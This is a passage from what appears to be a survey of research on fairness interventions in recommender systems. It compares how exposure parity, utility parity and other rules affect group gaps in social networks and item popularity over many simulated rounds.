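### Exposure parity and utility parity over 2,500 steps

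Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) included both of these differences between users in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. They simulated a network of 1,000 members, 65% of them in the majority, for 2,500 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. Connections are mutual, so each new one counts for both the member who asked for recommendations and the member the system recommended.

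The probabilities the researchers used to create the network imply that majority members start with about 34 connections on average and minority members with about 26, and that both groups are slightly homophilic (h is about 0.11 for the majority and 0.08 for the minority). Under the starting-advantage formula, the minority therefore starts at a disadvantage, unlike in G1, G2 and G4.

Members with more connections ask for recommendations more often. On average, someone with 26 connections waits about 658 steps between requests, someone with 34 waits 595, and someone with 100 waits 333. Members with large networks are also more likely to connect with the 20 people recommended to them. Shared connections and similar characteristics raise the chance further. The recommender doesn't use group membership to score candidates, but minority members still tend to get lower scores.

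Without an intervention, the majority's lead in average connections grew from about 30% to 60%. Within the groups also, the members who gained more than their group's average tended to be those who had started with larger networks.

Akpinar and colleagues then required exposure parity in every list. The recommender still chose the most useful suggestions for the person asking, but majority and minority members had to receive the same average exposure, weighted by position. This cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the members. The intervention worked by the usual one-round standard, but the gap in average connections still grew, although more slowly. Minority members ended up with only 2.1 more connections on average than without the rule.

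Utility parity multiplies each person's exposure by the probability that a recommendation leads to a connection, and requires the average of that product to be the same in both groups. Suppose the majority makes up 65% of users, and people accept 50% of suggestions to connect with someone in the majority and 40% of suggestions to connect with someone in the minority. Out of 100 suggestions, exposure parity gives the majority 65, which produce about 70% of the new connections. Utility parity gives the majority only about 60, which produce 65% of the connections. The total number of connections barely changes, from 46.5 to 46.

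In the simulation, Akpinar and colleagues found that utility parity brought the majority's share among recommended people who gained a connection to 65.4%, almost exactly the target, but its share of all new connection endpoints was still 68.7%. Since half of the endpoints belong to the people who asked for recommendations, majority members must have made up about 72% of that half. They asked more often and connected with more of the people on each list. Utility parity balances only who gains from being recommended, so it can't correct this imbalance among those who ask. The gap still grew, though more slowly than under exposure parity, and minority members averaged 2.6 more connections than with no intervention.

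The result depends on well-connected people being more active. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always be true, because someone with a very large network might stop looking at recommendations and wait for invitations. Platforms can check this in their own data. If the majority group does request recommendations more often, platforms would need a separate intervention for the people who receive them, such as showing recommendations to less active members more often.

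### The limit of exposure parity in an urn model

The simulation is too complex to solve mathematically, so Akpinar and colleagues also analyzed a simpler model based on Pólya urns, in which each draw changes the odds of the next. People join one at a time, and each newcomer makes exactly one connection. Under exposure parity, the recommender picks a group in proportion to its size and then a member of that group, favoring those with more connections. The newcomer accepts someone from their own group with probability p and someone from the other group with probability 1 − p. After a rejection, the recommender picks again.

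Let s be the minority's share of the newcomers, and write p_m and p_M for the in-group preferences of the minority and the majority. The formula for the minority's long-run share of connections can be rearranged as

a = ½ × [s + s × A + (1 − s) × B]

A = s × p_m / [s × p_m + (1 − s) × (1 − p_m)]

B = s × (1 − p_M) / [s × (1 − p_M) + (1 − s) × p_M]

The first s in the brackets accounts for the newcomers' own end of each connection. A is the probability that a minority newcomer connects to a minority member, and B is the probability that a majority newcomer does.

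If the minority is 35% of the population and both groups have an in-group preference of 0.7, then under exposure parity 56% of minority newcomers' connections and 19% of majority newcomers' connections go to the minority. The minority therefore receives 31.7% of the connections that newcomers make. Newcomers are themselves 35% minority, so averaging the two ends of these connections gives the minority a 33.3% share, which stays below its population share however long the rule runs. Without the rule, recommendations follow existing connections and the minority's share settles at about 32.2%. Exposure parity closes only about 40% of the shortfall, although both groups have the same in-group preference and everyone asks for recommendations equally often.

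In the urn model the gap settles at a fixed size, but in the simulation it was still growing after 2,500 steps. One likely reason is that a larger network also makes a connection more likely in the simulation, while the urn model keeps acceptance rates constant.

Akpinar and colleagues proved that a different rule can make the groups' average networks equal in the urn model. The rule adjusts recommendations to the minority's current share of connections, so that every newcomer connects to the minority with probability s. In the example, it fills 56% of a majority newcomer's suggestions with minority members, and 19% of a minority newcomer's. Both groups mostly see people from outside their own group, which offsets their preference for their own group.

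This makes the suggestions less relevant, as Fabbri and colleagues expected. Majority newcomers would accept 48% of them, compared with 56% under exposure parity, and minority newcomers would accept 38% instead of 44%. Utility parity has a similar effect to this rule, so the theory suggests that utility parity could keep networks equal if neither group sought connections more actively than the other.

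### Later tests with people

Later research on people recommenders also found that a fairness rule can miss its target over time. *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations* (Potka, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several fairness-aware and diversity-aware recommenders over 30 rounds on real networks, including Facebook friendships and Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress. The minority consisted of the smallest tightly linked communities, which together made up 15% of users. As in Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, every user accepted one suggestion and dropped a random link in each round, and the main outcome was the minority's visibility among the top 10% of users.

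Three of the methods often left the minority's visibility below 15%, and did little better than ordinary Node2Vec. One of them, FairWalk, uses random walks that choose between the groups with equal probability at each step. CrossWalk, which favours links near or across group boundaries, raised the minority's visibility well above 15%, and to more than 50% on the Facebook network. Changing its settings made little difference. Potka and colleagues worry that such high minority visibility could drive majority users away from the recommender.

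They also proposed their own method, MinWalk, which makes changes only around majority members who narrowly reach the top 10%. It raised visibility more moderately. MinWalk has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to target the measure the researchers used to judge it.

A method's results within groups didn't always match its results between groups. The Gini coefficient of connections fell over time under every method except a fairness-aware version of PageRank, which divides its scores between the groups in proportion to their size. That method usually produced the most unequal networks. CrossWalk overshot the group target, but its networks were often among the most equal.

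The timing of an intervention can matter as much as the rule. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations of content creators to follow in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*. They aimed for fairness between individuals, which is closer to Castillo's goal of similar exposure for similar items. In their model, everyone agrees on which creators are better, and users follow a new creator only if that creator is better than all those they already follow. An outcome is fair to the tenth-best creator, for example, if that creator ranks tenth or higher by number of followers.

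The intervention lasts only two rounds. It shows each user two creators, one after the other, and covers every possible pair in both orders so that no creator benefits from appearing first. An ordinary recommender then takes over. In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator had a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. Without the intervention, the worst-off creator had a fair outcome in only 57% or 58% of runs.

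Jaoua and colleagues then started the simulation from real film ratings instead of an empty network, treating the films as creators. The intervention helped when they included less than 5% of the rating history. The advantage had disappeared by about 5.3%, and with more history the intervention did worse than recommending by popularity. Some unfair states were impossible to reverse. For example, if everyone already follows the best and the third-best creator, nobody will follow the second-best, whatever the recommender suggests. This result comes from the strict assumption about whom users follow, but it is a good reason to start a test from the platform's current network, including its existing inequality.

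Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations*, give a more favourable result for people. Their paper analyses theoretically where a network settles and does not simulate successive rounds. In its model, groups differ in how many job opportunities they receive from outside the network. People who receive more than they need pass the rest on to their contacts. Each connection has a cost, which a recommendation removes.

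Suppose privileged people have a 60% chance of receiving two job leads and unprivileged people have a 20% chance, and otherwise they receive none. A job is worth 1 and a connection costs each person 0.2. Two privileged people would each gain 0.24 by connecting, which exceeds the cost, so they connect. A privileged person would gain only 0.08 from an unprivileged contact, so they refuse. Two unprivileged people would gain only 0.16 each, so they don't connect either. The privileged group's expected payoff, after the connection cost, rises from 3 to 3.2 times the unprivileged group's, even though nobody prefers their own group.

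If the platform instead recommends one contact from the other group to each person, everyone has a 68% chance of a job. Recommending contacts from the same group would give privileged people an 84% chance and unprivileged people a 36% chance, which averages 60% if the groups are the same size. Mixing the groups wastes fewer leads, so in this case the fairer policy is also more useful. Dwork and colleagues proved that recommending links across groups reduces inequality when the initial inequality is large enough and connection costs are low enough.

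The model by Dwork and colleagues assumes that people always accept a recommended link. In the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, exposure parity fell short because people did not always accept. Dwork and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which minority members' connection requests were accepted less often. Their analysis can't show how long the network takes to settle or whether the gap widens before it does.

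### Items and different feedback loops

The clearest evidence of lasting effects comes from systems that recommend items rather than people. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated about 50 rounds of film, music and product recommendations, with five repetitions. They re-ranked the lists from standard recommenders in every round. One method, xQuAD, promotes less popular items, and the other, Calibration, matches the popularity of the suggestions to that of each user's past choices.

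On a large film dataset, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but the effect was noticeable only at high settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On a product dataset with far fewer ratings per item, the methods sometimes had little effect, and under one recommender fairness could decline over time even at high settings.

The results would probably be weaker with people, for two reasons. In the simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues, users pick one of 30 suggestions at random, so an item that moves onto the list is as likely to gain a user as any other on it. Films also aren't users who request recommendations, so they can't gain an advantage by being more active. Akpinar and colleagues found that differences in acceptance and activity kept the gap growing. The item study also compares popular items with less popular ones, not demographic groups.

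De Pasquale and colleagues argue that no fairness intervention benefits every system, because the right choice depends on the feedback loop. They cite research on hiring, lending and education, where the same kind of rule has helped some disadvantaged groups and harmed others. Their example concerns content creators who are likely to leave a platform if they get less than 10% of the exposure. One creator appeals to 200 users, another mainly to a group of ten, and a third to almost nobody. A recommender that gives every user their favourite creator leaves the second creator with 5% of the exposure. Once that creator leaves, the value of the ten users' best option falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

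Guaranteeing every creator slightly more than 10% of the exposure keeps the niche creator, but also forces the platform to promote the unpopular one. Guaranteeing exposure in proportion to each creator's relevance keeps the niche creator with less harm to the other users. But the equal guarantee could be better if the aim were to prevent polarisation and the unpopular creator were the only one presenting a certain viewpoint.
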